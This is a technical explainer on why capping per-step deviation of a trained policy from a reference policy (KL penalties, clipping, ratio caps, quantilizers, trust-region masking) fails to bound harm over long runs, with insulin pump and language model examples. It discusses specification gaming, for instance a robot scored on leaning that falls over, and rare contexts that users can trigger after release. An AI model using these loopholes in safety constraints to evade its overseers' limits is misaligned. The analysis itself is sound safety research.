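# Why bounding per-step deviation from a reference policy fails to bound trajectory-level harm

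## Reference policies, per-step limits and harm over a whole run

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state a system can be in. Developers who train a new policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) often start from a policy they already trust, called the reference policy, and limit how far the new one may depart from it at each step. Language-model developers do this by penalizing changes from the reference policy's word probabilities. Robotics developers usually use a capped residual, a learned correction of limited size that the robot adds to its existing controller's action.

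Per-step limits are appealing because a system that behaves almost like a trusted one at every step is sometimes almost as safe over a whole run. But small departures can also add up, or the system can amplify them, until it reaches states that the trusted policy would almost never have reached. A developer can't tell which case applies from the size of the per-step limit alone.

### The parts of a run

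An insulin pump might give a dose every five minutes. Its state is the current glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the time since the last meal. Its action is the next dose. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it. For one day, T is 288. The pump and the patient form a closed loop, because each dose changes the glucose level that later doses depend on. Insulin also acts over hours, so the effects of successive doses overlap.

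The unsafe set contains the states that are harmful to enter. For the pump, suppose these are the states with glucose below 54 mg/dL, a level clinicians treat as serious.

Language models fit the same description. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the state is the user's prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Horizons here are long. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search agent whose trajectories grew to 62,000 tokens during training. The agent wrote only about 10,000 of them. Most of the rest was tool output, so this too is a closed loop in which what the agent writes determines what it reads next.

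### Three measures of one small departure

Suppose that in some state the pump gives either nothing or one unit. The reference policy gives the unit with probability 0.1 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.2. There are three common ways to measure this per-step deviation.

The KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, with the expectation under the new policy:

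KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event, which here is 0.1. The third measure is the size of the action difference, which here is 0.1 units because the average dose rises from 0.1 to 0.2 units.

Capping one of these measures does not necessarily cap the others. If the reference always gives 1.0 units and the new policy always gives 1.1, the actions differ by only 0.1 units, but the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, since the reference never gives 1.1. This is why engineers with deterministic controllers tend to cap the action difference, while language-model developers, whose policies are probabilistic and whose actions have no natural size, tend to use KL.

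KL is also attractive for safety because it heavily penalizes actions that the reference almost never takes, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Raising an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.0002 nats. Raising it from one in a million to 0.01 adds about 0.08 nats, some four hundred times as much, although the total variation is 0.01 in both cases.

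This protection does not extend to actions that the new policy stops taking. If it drops an action the reference takes 10% of the time, the KL penalty is only 0.105 nats, even if that action was the one that rescued the patient from a low. Swapping the two policies in the formula would make the penalty infinite, so it matters which way round a developer computes it.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

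The standard objective for fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write it in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a response drawn from π, r(x) is its reward and β sets how much reward justifies a given departure. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the form that most code uses: the reward arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty falls on each token as β times the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities.

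This penalty is weaker than a cap on divergence. The policy that maximises the objective is π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) divided by a constant, so the odds of a response grow exponentially with its reward. Suppose one kind of response scores 1 point more than everything else and the reference produces it once in a million tries. The optimal policy produces it about 2% of the time with β at 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with β at 0.05. Ma and colleagues write the same idea as a true cap, requiring the divergence to stay below some δ, but a penalty with fixed β guarantees no particular δ unless the reward is also bounded.

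Developers want the penalty for several reasons. Korbak and colleagues stress that without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the model loses fluency and variety. A second reason is that the reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements, is reliable only on text like its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as keeping the policy near such text. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a third reason, preserving abilities from pretraining. These reasons mostly concern text quality and training stability. The safety reason, which Cohen and colleagues state more directly, is that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy should stay unlikely.

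Developers in 2026 differ in how they use KL regularisation. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with it, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) called it ubiquitous. Two months later, *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model, said its developers had removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the term but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialist models with similar settings, then merges more than ten of them into one model by minimising a KL divergence to each. This divergence pulls the merged model towards new teachers rather than holding it near an old policy.

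Smaller projects also differ on whether to apply a KL penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assess scientific papers, uses a coefficient of 0.1. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the KL term in its loss formula but sets the coefficient to zero, so readers need to check the settings as well as the formula. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their training methods, and the leading closed models may be trained differently.

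Ma and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the penalty, on dialogue and on programming problems. With the fixed penalty, the reward levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then fell suddenly as the divergence spiked.

Many training runs that drop the KL penalty still use clipping, a per-step limit that removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value under the policy that generated the training data. *GLM-5* sets the clipping range at 0.8 to 1.28 times that value. But the policy that generated the data is a recent version of the model, so the reference point changes during training. Some KL penalties also use a reference that changes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends resetting the reference to the latest policy at intervals, because many local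 improvements can then take the model to the optimum.

That helps learning but is a problem for anyone relying on the policy to stay close to the original. In the pump example, the step from probability 0.1 to 0.2 has a divergence of 0.044 nats. Five steps of that divergence, each measured from where the last one ended, raise the probability from 0.1 to about 0.76. The divergence from the original policy is then 1.2 nats, over five times the sum of the five steps' divergences. The reference policy is fixed from here on unless stated otherwise.

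### What a per-step limit leaves open

Trajectory-level harm is the probability that a run enters the unsafe set at any step up to T. When some unsafe states are worse than others, it is instead the expected total severity over the steps the run spends in them. For the pump, it might be the chance of at least one serious low in a day. That chance depends on the policy, how the patient's body responds and how long the run lasts, but a per-step limit constrains only the policy.

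For any per-step cap above zero, however small, there is an environment, a horizon and a reference policy whose probability of harm is arbitrarily close to 0, along with a new policy that stays within the cap in every state but whose probability of harm is arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for all three measures of deviation. A cap set without regard to the horizon, the dynamics and where the deviation is measured therefore implies no bound on the probability of harm better than the trivial bound of 1.

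The claim assumes that the cap is chosen before the environment. A developer who already knows the environment can often give a much stronger guarantee. If a run lasts a single step, a total variation of 0.01 can raise the probability of harm by at most 0.01. The claim is about what a per-step limit guarantees, and many systems that satisfy such a limit will be safe.

The pump example illustrates all three missing pieces. The horizon matters because a slightly higher chance of an extra dose has little effect in one decision but more over 288. The dynamics matter because an extra tenth of a unit may wear off before the next meal or add to insulin that is still active. Where the deviation occurs matters because a pump that matches its reference closely on ordinary afternoons may differ from it sharply when glucose is already low.

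### Four readings of "per-step limit"

The place is where published limits are most often ambiguous. Write D(s) for the deviation in state s. Now imagine a pump whose new policy is nearly identical to the reference in ordinary states, with D(s) = 0.001 nats, and very different when glucose is low and falling, with D(s) = 2 nats. That is roughly the cost of turning a 10% action into a 95% one. The reference policy withholds insulin in the low state and soon leaves it, so it spends one step in a thousand there. The new policy keeps dosing and gets stuck, so it spends one step in ten there. The size of the deviation then depends heavily on the reading:

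| Reading | What the limit applies to | Value for this pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in every state | The largest D(s) anywhere | 2 nats |
| Average over the reference policy's states | Mean D(s) where the reference policy goes | 0.003 nats |
| Average over the new policy's states | Mean D(s) where the new policy goes | 0.20 nats |
| Sum over the run | Expected total of D(s) along the new policy's trajectory | 58 nats a day |

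A cap in every state is the strongest of the per-step readings, since it also limits both averages. But it is hard to check for a language model, which has far too many possible contexts to test. Developers can estimate averages from samples, but these estimates give no weight to states that never appear in the sample. This problem is worst when the data comes from the reference policy. The pump above would easily pass a limit of 0.01 nats, because the test rarely visits the states that the pump ruins.

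*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses both averages in the same training run. It applies a penalty to some of the tokens that the new policy samples, and separately checks divergence on 170 reference examples against a threshold of 0.01. Passing the check is some evidence that the model still behaves normally on familiar text, but only weak evidence about how it behaves in contexts that only the new policy would produce.

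The sum over the run is T times the average over the new policy's states, so a fixed limit on the sum allows less deviation per step as runs get longer, but a fixed limit on the average does not. *DeepSeek-V3.2* divides the penalty for each response by the response's length. At 0.01 nats per token, a reply of 100 tokens and one of 10,000 tokens therefore receive the same penalty, although the first departs from the reference by 1 nat in total and the second by 100.

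*Advantage Matching* (2026) instead writes the penalty as a sum along the new policy's trajectory, with a discount that can shrink the weight of later steps. If the discount factor were 0.99, a departure on the pump's last step of the day would count for about an eighteenth as much as the same departure on the first step. An undiscounted sum weights every step equally. By the chain rule, it equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete trajectories, and Pinsker's inequality converts that into a bound on how much the probability of harm can rise.

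A cap on this sum is a divergence budget. The sum is averaged over random variation between runs, so the policy might deviate far more than the budget suggests when a patient eats unusual meals. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by defining their constraint with a maximum over all possible responses from the environment, so the budget must hold even for the worst sequence of meals.

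## How small differences in probability add up over a run

A cap on the per-step deviation in every state limits how much likelier harm can become over a whole run, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. How loose it is depends on the number of steps and on which measure of deviation the developer capped. Below, h_ref is the probability of harm under the reference policy and h is the probability under the new one.

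### Total variation adds

Total variation is also the probability that two policies choose different actions in the same state, when their draws are paired to match as often as possible. This makes it easy to track over a run. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper about a physical model of disordered magnets, uses this reading to prove that the total variation over independent steps is at most the sum of the distances at each step.

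A similar argument works in a closed loop. Let ε be the cap, and run the two policies side by side, giving both the same luck from the environment. As long as they have agreed on every action they are in the same state, so the chance that they part at the next step is at most ε. The chance that they are still together after T steps is at least (1 − ε)^T. Harm can strike one run and spare the other only if they have parted, so

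|h − h_ref| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the same factor, 1 − (1 − α)^t, in a bound on how differently two policies perform after t steps.

For the insulin pump, with 288 decisions a day and a cap of 0.01, the limit is 0.94, and a pump can reach it. Suppose a single dose of ten units causes dangerously low blood sugar. If the reference policy never gives that dose and the new policy gives it with probability 0.01 at every step, harm rises from no days under the reference to 94% of days under the new policy. To hold the increase to one percentage point by this rule, a developer would need a cap of about 0.000035.

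Many systems stay far below the limit. If a coin's chance of heads moves from 0.50 to 0.52, a total variation of 0.02, the probability of any event over 100 flips changes by at most about 0.16. If the pump gave its dangerous dose with probability 0.02, the change after 100 steps would be 0.87, although the total variation per step is the same. For independent steps, the true total lies between the square root of the summed squares (0.2 for the coin) and the plain sum, up to a constant factor. Kontorovich (2024) showed in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that no formula using only the per-step distances can narrow this gap, which grows with the square root of the number of steps.

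What settles the matter is how common the action is. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula for repeated yes-or-no choices with probabilities p and p′. Up to a constant factor, the total variation after n steps is the smallest of

1, n|p − p′| and √n |p − p′| / √((p + p′)(2 − p − p′))

For the coin, the last denominator is almost exactly 1, so the distance grows with √n. For an action that is very rare under both policies, the denominator is tiny, and the distance grows with n until the action has probably happened at least once. Total variation is therefore a poor guide when the new policy has started to do something that the reference never did. KL divergence does separate the two cases, since it is 0.0008 nats per flip for the coin and infinite for the dangerous dose.

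### KL divergence adds, and converts better

A trajectory's probability is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each new state. Dividing the new policy's product by the reference policy's cancels everything that belongs to the environment, since both policies face the same one. The logarithm of what remains is a sum over steps of ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)). Averaging that sum over runs of the new policy gives the KL chain rule:

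KL(trajectories) = Σ_t E[ KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t)) ], with s_t drawn from the new policy's runs

The result is an equality, so a cap of δ nats in every state gives a trajectory divergence of at most Tδ. The average is over the states that the new policy visits, because the new policy is the first argument of the KL divergence. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the rule for language models with the arguments swapped, so their average is over text from the policy that generated the training data. Both versions are correct, but a developer who measures the divergence for one cannot use that number in the other.

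Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a limit on harm. It holds for any pair of distributions and any event:

|h − h_ref| ≤ √(KL / 2) ≤ √(Tδ / 2)

Adding the per-token divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality gives a much tighter limit than applying it to each token and adding the results, because the square root is taken only once. Li and colleagues use the example of a 4,096-token response with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence per token. The trajectory divergence is then at most 0.41 nats, so no outcome's probability can change by more than 0.45. Applying the inequality to each token first would give a limit of 4,096 times 0.007, or about 29, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1.

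Measuring total variation directly does little to help the second method. Li and colleagues also consider a measured cap of 0.005 per token, somewhat tighter than the 0.007 that Pinsker's inequality gives. With the measured cap, adding up the distances gives a tighter bound than the KL route for one token, the same bound for two, and a looser bound for any longer run. Guarantees that a policy update will improve performance rely on the same two calculations and also weaken as runs get longer.

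Pinsker's inequality stops being informative once the total KL divergence reaches 2 nats, because its limit is then 1. The limit from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, |h − h_ref| ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), stays below 1 for any finite KL. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it becomes tighter than Pinsker's above 1.594 nats. The practical gain is small, since at 8 nats the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is 0.9998.

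### Probability ratios multiply

A developer can also cap the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, so that no action is ever more than c times as likely as under the reference. The ratios multiply along a trajectory, which makes every trajectory at most c^T times as likely as before. Adding up the harmful trajectories gives

h ≤ c^T · h_ref

With c at 1.01, the factor is about 18 over the pump's day and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

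That growth can actually occur. Suppose a warehouse robot stops to check its position at 1% of its steps, chosen at random, and will collide with something if it goes 1,000 steps without a check. Under the reference policy, the chance of going 1,000 steps without a check is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a new policy moves on with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.99, a ratio of 1.01, the chance of a collision becomes 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Any single step under the new policy would still look normal, because the reference policy also moves on without a check at almost every step.

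Ratio caps have a well-developed theory because of the quantilizer, a design that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, presented at a workshop in 2016. An ordinary optimizer takes the action with the highest expected score. A q-quantilizer instead keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the reference's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

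This guarantee is appealing because it holds for any cost that is never negative, even one that the score leaves out completely, so nobody has to know what the cost is. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the hidden part of the designer's goal can only subtract from the score. The guarantee no longer holds if the hidden part can also add to the score without limit.

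Quantilizing each action can be far more dangerous than quantilizing the whole plan. If the warehouse robot quantilizes each action with q = 0.99, it discards only the lowest-ranked 1% of what the reference policy does. Position checks make up exactly that 1%, because they are slow and so rank last. The robot therefore never checks its position again, and a collision becomes certain, 23,000 times as likely as before. If the robot instead draws complete plans from the reference policy, with every random choice settled in advance, and quantilizes those, the same q multiplies the chance of a collision by at most about 1.01. Even with q = 0.1, the chance is at most 1 in 2,300.

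Quantilizing each action is safe in the special case where total harm is a sum of separate harms, each depending only on one step's action. The expected total then rises by at most a factor of 1/q. This might be true of a clerk who prices unrelated orders, but it is not true of the robot, whose harm comes from a combination of steps that are harmless one at a time. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

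Carey tested the whole-plan version on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real goal. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. A standard reinforcement learner leaned and fell over. Carey ranked 3,835 human-played runs by the faulty score and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction. Networks that imitated the top 1% hopped clearly better than those that imitated all the runs. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation but still beat the reinforcement learner.

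The pinball result is awkward for the theory because pinball was the only one of the three tasks to which the guarantee applied. Carey points out that, unlike in the theorem, the agent has only a sample of the reference's behavior and the network only approximates the quantilized distribution. A network trained on the best runs still chooses one action at a time, so its errors can multiply over a run, which whole-plan quantilizing was meant to prevent.

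*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes another way to avoid repeated choices. The agent picks one policy at random from those that seem to earn a high reward, then follows it indefinitely. It loses true reward only in proportion to the share of apparently good states whose reward signal is false.

### A walk of 10,000 steps

A random walk is one of the simplest systems in which small differences accumulate. The state is a position that starts at 0, and at each of 10,000 steps the policy moves it up or down by 1. The run is harmful if the final position is above 400. At every position, the reference policy moves up with probability 0.50 and the new policy with probability 0.52.

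Under the reference, the average final position is 0 and its standard deviation is √10,000 = 100. Ending above 400 therefore means ending more than four standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of 0.00003, or about 1 in 30,000, under the normal approximation. Under the new policy, each step moves the position up by 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 on average, so the average final position is 400. The standard deviation is still almost 100. The walk now ends above 400 with probability 0.496.

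The per-step divergence is

0.52 ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats

which is tiny by the standards of language-model training, and yet harm has become some 16,000 times as likely. Nothing in the environment amplified the change. The drift simply grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random spread that would hide it grows only with the square root.

Avital and colleagues mention that total variation also determines how well an observer can tell which of two equally likely sources produced some data. The best possible guess is right with probability ½(1 + TV). An observer who watches one step of the walk can identify the policy 51% of the time. After all 10,000 steps, the total variation is about 0.95 and the observer is right 98% of the time. Any long-run statistic that would let an observer tell the policies apart could also define an unsafe set.

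The composition rules give little help here. Combining total variation across steps gives a limit within 10^-80 of 1. The trajectory divergence is 10,000 × 0.0008 = 8 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 2, although it can never exceed 1. The ratio rule gives the loosest limit, because the largest per-step ratio is 1.04 and 1.04^10,000 is about 10^170.

Tightening the per-step cap does not help if the run gets proportionally longer. In a walk of a million steps, with the unsafe set again four standard deviations out, at 4,000, raising the chance of going up from 0.500 to 0.502 is enough to make harm as likely as not. The per-step divergence is a hundred times smaller, at 0.000008 nats, but the total is still 8 nats. If the developer had instead kept the total fixed at 0.01 nats over the original 10,000 steps, a constant shift could have raised the chance of going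 up only to 0.5007, and the chance of harm from about 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

### What a total budget guarantees

That last figure applies to only one way of using 0.01 nats. A divergence budget also bounds the probability of harm for every other way, and for rare harms this bound is much tighter than the one from Pinsker's inequality.

The reason is the data-processing inequality, which holds that discarding detail can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Take all the possible trajectories and record only whether each one was harmful. Each policy's distribution shrinks to a single probability, h or h_ref, and the divergence between these two-outcome distributions cannot exceed the trajectory divergence. With a total budget of B nats,

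h ln(h / h_ref) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h) / (1 − h_ref)) ≤ B

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) lists this inequality among the standard facts its proofs use. It is at least as tight as the earlier inequalities, because one can prove both Pinsker's and Bretagnolle–Huber by first reducing the problem to two outcomes, as *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) shows. It has no closed-form solution for h, so the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends solving it numerically, which a computer does almost instantly.

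Suppose the budget is 10 nats and harm is a one-in-a-million event under the reference. Trying values of h, a harm probability of 0.76 needs 9.95 nats and one of 0.77 needs 10.10. The limit is therefore about 0.76. Other budgets give the following limits for the same event:

| Total budget (nats) | Highest probability of harm | Largest increase by Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.07 |
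| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.41 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.76 | no limit |
| 13.8 | 1 | no limit |

For the 8-nat random walk, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.82 on the probability of harm. The true probability was 0.50, so the limit is loose, but it is the only one so far that excludes anything of practical interest. It is loose partly because a constant shift uses more divergence than necessary. A policy that adjusts its choices to its current position could reach the same 0.50 in that walk with about 4.5 nats, which matters when the policy comes from an optimizer.

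A result from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) in *ThinkSafe* explains the last row of the table. They prove that confining a model to a set of responses requires a KL divergence of at least −ln α nats from the original model, where α is the probability that the original model's response falls in the set. They apply this to retraining a model on those of its own responses that a safety filter accepts. If the filter accepts 90% of them, the minimum divergence is only 0.105 nats. The same formula applies when the set contains only harmful responses, and for a one-in-a-million set the minimum is 13.8 nats. It also applies to a quantilizer that works on whole plans. Keeping the top tenth of plans gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the entire run, however long the run is.

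A safer reference policy helps less than one might hope, because the deviation needed to make a harm likely grows only with the logarithm of how rare the harm is under the reference. With a 10-nat budget, the harm's probability can reach 0.76 if it is one in a million under the reference, and 0.52 if it is one in a billion. At one in a trillion the limit is 0.39, about half the first figure, even though the reference's risk is a million times lower.

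Small budgets limit harm much more tightly. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves the closed-form bound B ≥ h ln(h / h_ref) − h. For the 10-nat example, it gives a limit of 0.79 instead of 0.76, so it is only slightly looser. It also implies that h never exceeds the larger of B and 7.4 times h_ref, which can be worked out by hand. A developer who can accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, and whose reference policy is much safer than that, can therefore set the total budget at 0.001 nats. Over 10,000 steps, though, this leaves an average of one ten-millionth of a nat per step.

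If a language model diverges from its reference model by 0.01 nats per token, the total over a 10,000-token response is 100 nats. That is enough to make certain an event that the reference model would produce once in 10^43 tries. Training won't necessarily find or favor such an event, but the divergence figure alone cannot rule it out.

A very small budget also prevents most of what developers train models for. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the two-outcome inequality to a model learning to solve mathematical problems. By that inequality, raising the chance of a correct answer on a problem from 1% to 90% takes at least 3.8 nats, which would also be enough to raise the chance of a one-in-a-million harm to 32%. KL divergence doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good or bad, so a developer who wants to allow rare successes but prevent rare disasters needs another constraint that distinguishes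 them.

A KL budget also guarantees less than a ratio cap when trajectory-level harm is measured as an expected total and a few runs are enormously worse than the rest. Limiting the probability of those runs may not be enough. Suppose a one-in-a-million event causes a million units of harm, so that the expected harm under the reference is 1. A budget of 1 nat lets the expected harm reach about 95,000. Quantilizing whole plans with q = 0.37 also has a trajectory divergence of about 1 nat, but its expected harm cannot exceed 2.7.

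### Events the reference policy makes impossible

If h_ref is exactly zero, any h above zero makes the divergence infinite, because the logarithm contains a division by zero. A policy with a finite trajectory divergence therefore has zero probability of causing a harm that is impossible under the reference. This holds whether the budget is 0.01 nats or 10,000, regardless of how long the run is or how hard an optimizer searches.

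Total variation offers nothing similar, as the example of the pump that gave a dangerous dose on 94% of days shows. KL divergence with the reference policy placed first does not either. It is only 0.01 nats per step for that pump, because with this order the formula gives no weight to actions that the reference never takes.

The guarantee requires the probability of harm under the reference, h_ref, to be exactly zero, which is true of few systems. A language model normally assigns every token some positive probability, so every finite text is possible, and texts differ only in how much divergence from the reference is needed to make them likely. A 50-token passage whose tokens each have a 1% chance under the reference has a probability of 10^−100, and making it certain takes 230 nats of divergence. A 23,000-token response that averages 0.01 nats per token reaches that total. The environment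 can also make h_ref positive, as when a patient can have a serious low through exercise alone, even if the pump's reference policy never contributes to one.

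## Why guarantees for policy updates weaken with length

Starting from the reference policy, developers repeatedly collect runs from the current policy and adjust it slightly, often hundreds of times. Here the purpose of a per-step limit is instead to guarantee that each adjustment raises the expected reward. That guarantee weakens with the length of a run even faster than the limits on harm do, and it does not restrict how far the policy can move from the reference over many adjustments.

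Write μ for the policy that generated the latest batch of runs, and π for the policy after the adjustment.

### The performance-difference identity

Suppose each run ends with a reward between 0 and 1, and let J be its expected value. The advantage of an action in some state is the expected reward if the run takes that action and then follows μ, minus the expected reward if μ chooses this action too. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used advantages to write the difference between two policies exactly:

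J(π) − J(μ) = Σ_t E[ A_μ(s_t, a_t) ], with s_t and a_t from π's runs

This holds because μ's run can be turned into π's by switching one action at a time from μ to π, starting with the first. When π takes the first few actions and μ takes the rest, giving π one more action changes the expected reward by the average advantage of π's choice in the states π has reached by then. Over all T actions, these changes add up to the full difference in expected reward between the two policies.

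The difficulty is that the developer has runs from μ, while the identity needs the states that π would visit. Trust-region methods therefore maximise a surrogate, which keeps π's actions but takes the states from μ:

L(π) = Σ_t E[ A_μ(s_t, a_t) ], with s_t from μ's runs and a_t from π

A developer can estimate the surrogate from existing data by weighting each recorded action by π(a|s)/μ(a|s). The surrogate has the same value and slope as the true difference at π = μ, so it is accurate for very small changes to the policy. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to μ, under some per-step cap, for the developer to rely on the surrogate.

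Suppose the insulin pump's reward is 1 for a day without a serious low and 0 otherwise, so that any drop in expected reward equals the rise in the probability of harm. The patient can tolerate one five-unit dose a day, but a second causes a serious low. The old policy never gives a five-unit dose, and the new one gives it with probability 0.001 at each of the day's 288 steps. The new policy then causes a serious low on 3.4% of days, but the surrogate estimates the change in expected reward as exactly zero. This is because the surrogate evaluates the new policy's actions only in states the old policy reaches. In those states the patient has not yet had a five-unit dose, so one such dose is harmless.

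### Where the square comes from

Over half a day, the same pump would cause a low only 0.9% of the time, so doubling the run's length nearly quadruples the surrogate's error. Li and colleagues give the general argument. Let ε be an upper bound on the total variation distance between π and μ in every state.

- In any state, the average advantage of π's actions is at most 2ε in size. The average for μ's own actions is zero by definition, so π can gain or lose only through the probability it shifts between actions.
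- By step t, the distributions of states that the two policies have reached differ by a total variation of at most (t − 1)ε, because earlier deviations add up.
- The surrogate averages the advantage over the wrong states, so its error at step t is at most 2 × 2ε × (t − 1)ε, or 4(t − 1)ε².

Adding up the T steps gives

|error| ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε²

Each term multiplies a shift in action by a shift in context that has built up since the start of the run. Another way to see this is that a run of T steps contains T(T − 1)/2 pairs of steps, and the chance of deviating at both steps of a pair is about ε². The surrogate correctly counts the effect of each deviation on its own but omits their combined effect, as in the case of the pump's two doses.

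### Surrogate error is not harm

The quadratic growth applies to the error of an estimate, but the probability of harm can change by at most Tε, which grows linearly with T.

The surrogate's estimate can be very different from the true rise in harm. In the earlier pump example, a single ten-unit dose causes a low, and the new policy gives such a dose with probability 0.01 at every step. The surrogate adds up 288 effects of 0.01 to get a rise in harm of 2.88, which is impossible for a probability. The true rise is 0.94. The surrogate overestimates it by 1.94 because it counts every dose as if it were the first of the day.

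The error can't keep growing quadratically. The true change is at most 1 and the surrogate is at most Tε in size, so the error is at most 1 + Tε. Once Tε is well above 1, the quadratic bound greatly overstates the error.

A large bound on the surrogate's error therefore shows that the developer can't rely on the surrogate to tell whether an update helped, but it isn't evidence that harm has changed much. This unreliability also matters for safety, because constrained policy optimisation uses the same kind of surrogate to estimate how much harm an update will cause.

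### The bounds at 4,096 tokens

Li and colleagues apply this classical bound to their earlier example, in which the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats per token and the reward is at most 1. The bound on the surrogate's error is 0.99 for a response of 100 tokens and 1,677 for one of 4,096 tokens. To bring the bound below 1 at the longer length, a developer would need to cap the divergence at about 0.00000006 nats per token.

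They then derive tighter bounds. One uses the KL chain rule and Pinsker's inequality to show that the shift in context grows at most with the square root of the number of steps taken. The resulting error bound grows as T^1.5 and comes to 35, down from 1,677, although the simple limit of 1 + Tε already gives about 30 here.

Their best figures are 8.2 and 4.1, from bounds that grow linearly with T, but these bounds require more than the per-token cap. The 8.2 figure requires the KL divergence over the whole response to be only 0.01 nats, when the cap alone would allow 0.41. The 4.1 figure also requires the developer to have measured total variation directly, at no more than 0.005 per token and 0.05 over the whole response.

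Both figures still exceed the full range of the reward. Under the assumptions behind the 4.1 figure, no outcome's probability can change by more than 0.05, which tightly limits harm. The real gain can't exceed 0.05 either, yet the developer would need a surrogate gain above 4.1 to certify the update as an improvement. Li and colleagues call the result non-vacuous, but at this length it would hardly ever certify a real update.

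### A small total can hide a large deviation

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, and Li and colleagues prove that a developer can't infer that maximum from the total divergence. Suppose μ reaches one context with probability p, and the policies differ by 1 nat there and are identical everywhere else. The total divergence, averaged over μ's runs, is then p. As p approaches zero, so does the total, but the largest per-token divergence stays at 1 nat.

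This is less worrying for harm than for the surrogate. The policies agree until they reach the special context, so π reaches it no more often than μ does, and the probability of harm can rise by at most p. But p depends on the prompts in the data. If users can trigger the context deliberately, it may be far more common after release than in training.

### Masking whole responses

Clipping, the usual per-step limit, does not cap the largest divergence. It removes some tokens from the update, but π and μ still differ at those tokens as much as before. It can also leave very large errors in the update. Developers usually generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a rounding difference can send a token through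 different ones. The token might then have a probability of 0.001 in one program and 0.9 in the other, a ratio of 900. If the response scored badly, clipping does not reduce that ratio, and the update can be enormous.

Li and colleagues propose trust region masking instead, which computes the exact KL divergence at every token and discards the whole response if the largest value exceeds a threshold. The improvement guarantee still requires the divergence to stay within the threshold in every context the model could reach, and if it does, the mask never discards anything. They therefore use the share of accepted responses to check this assumption, and recommend keeping it above 70%. But a single discarded response shows that the assumption is false, so an acceptance rate of 70% is at best a sign of stable training.

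The mask also discards long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 breaks the threshold, the mask keeps about 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens and 37% of those with 10,000.

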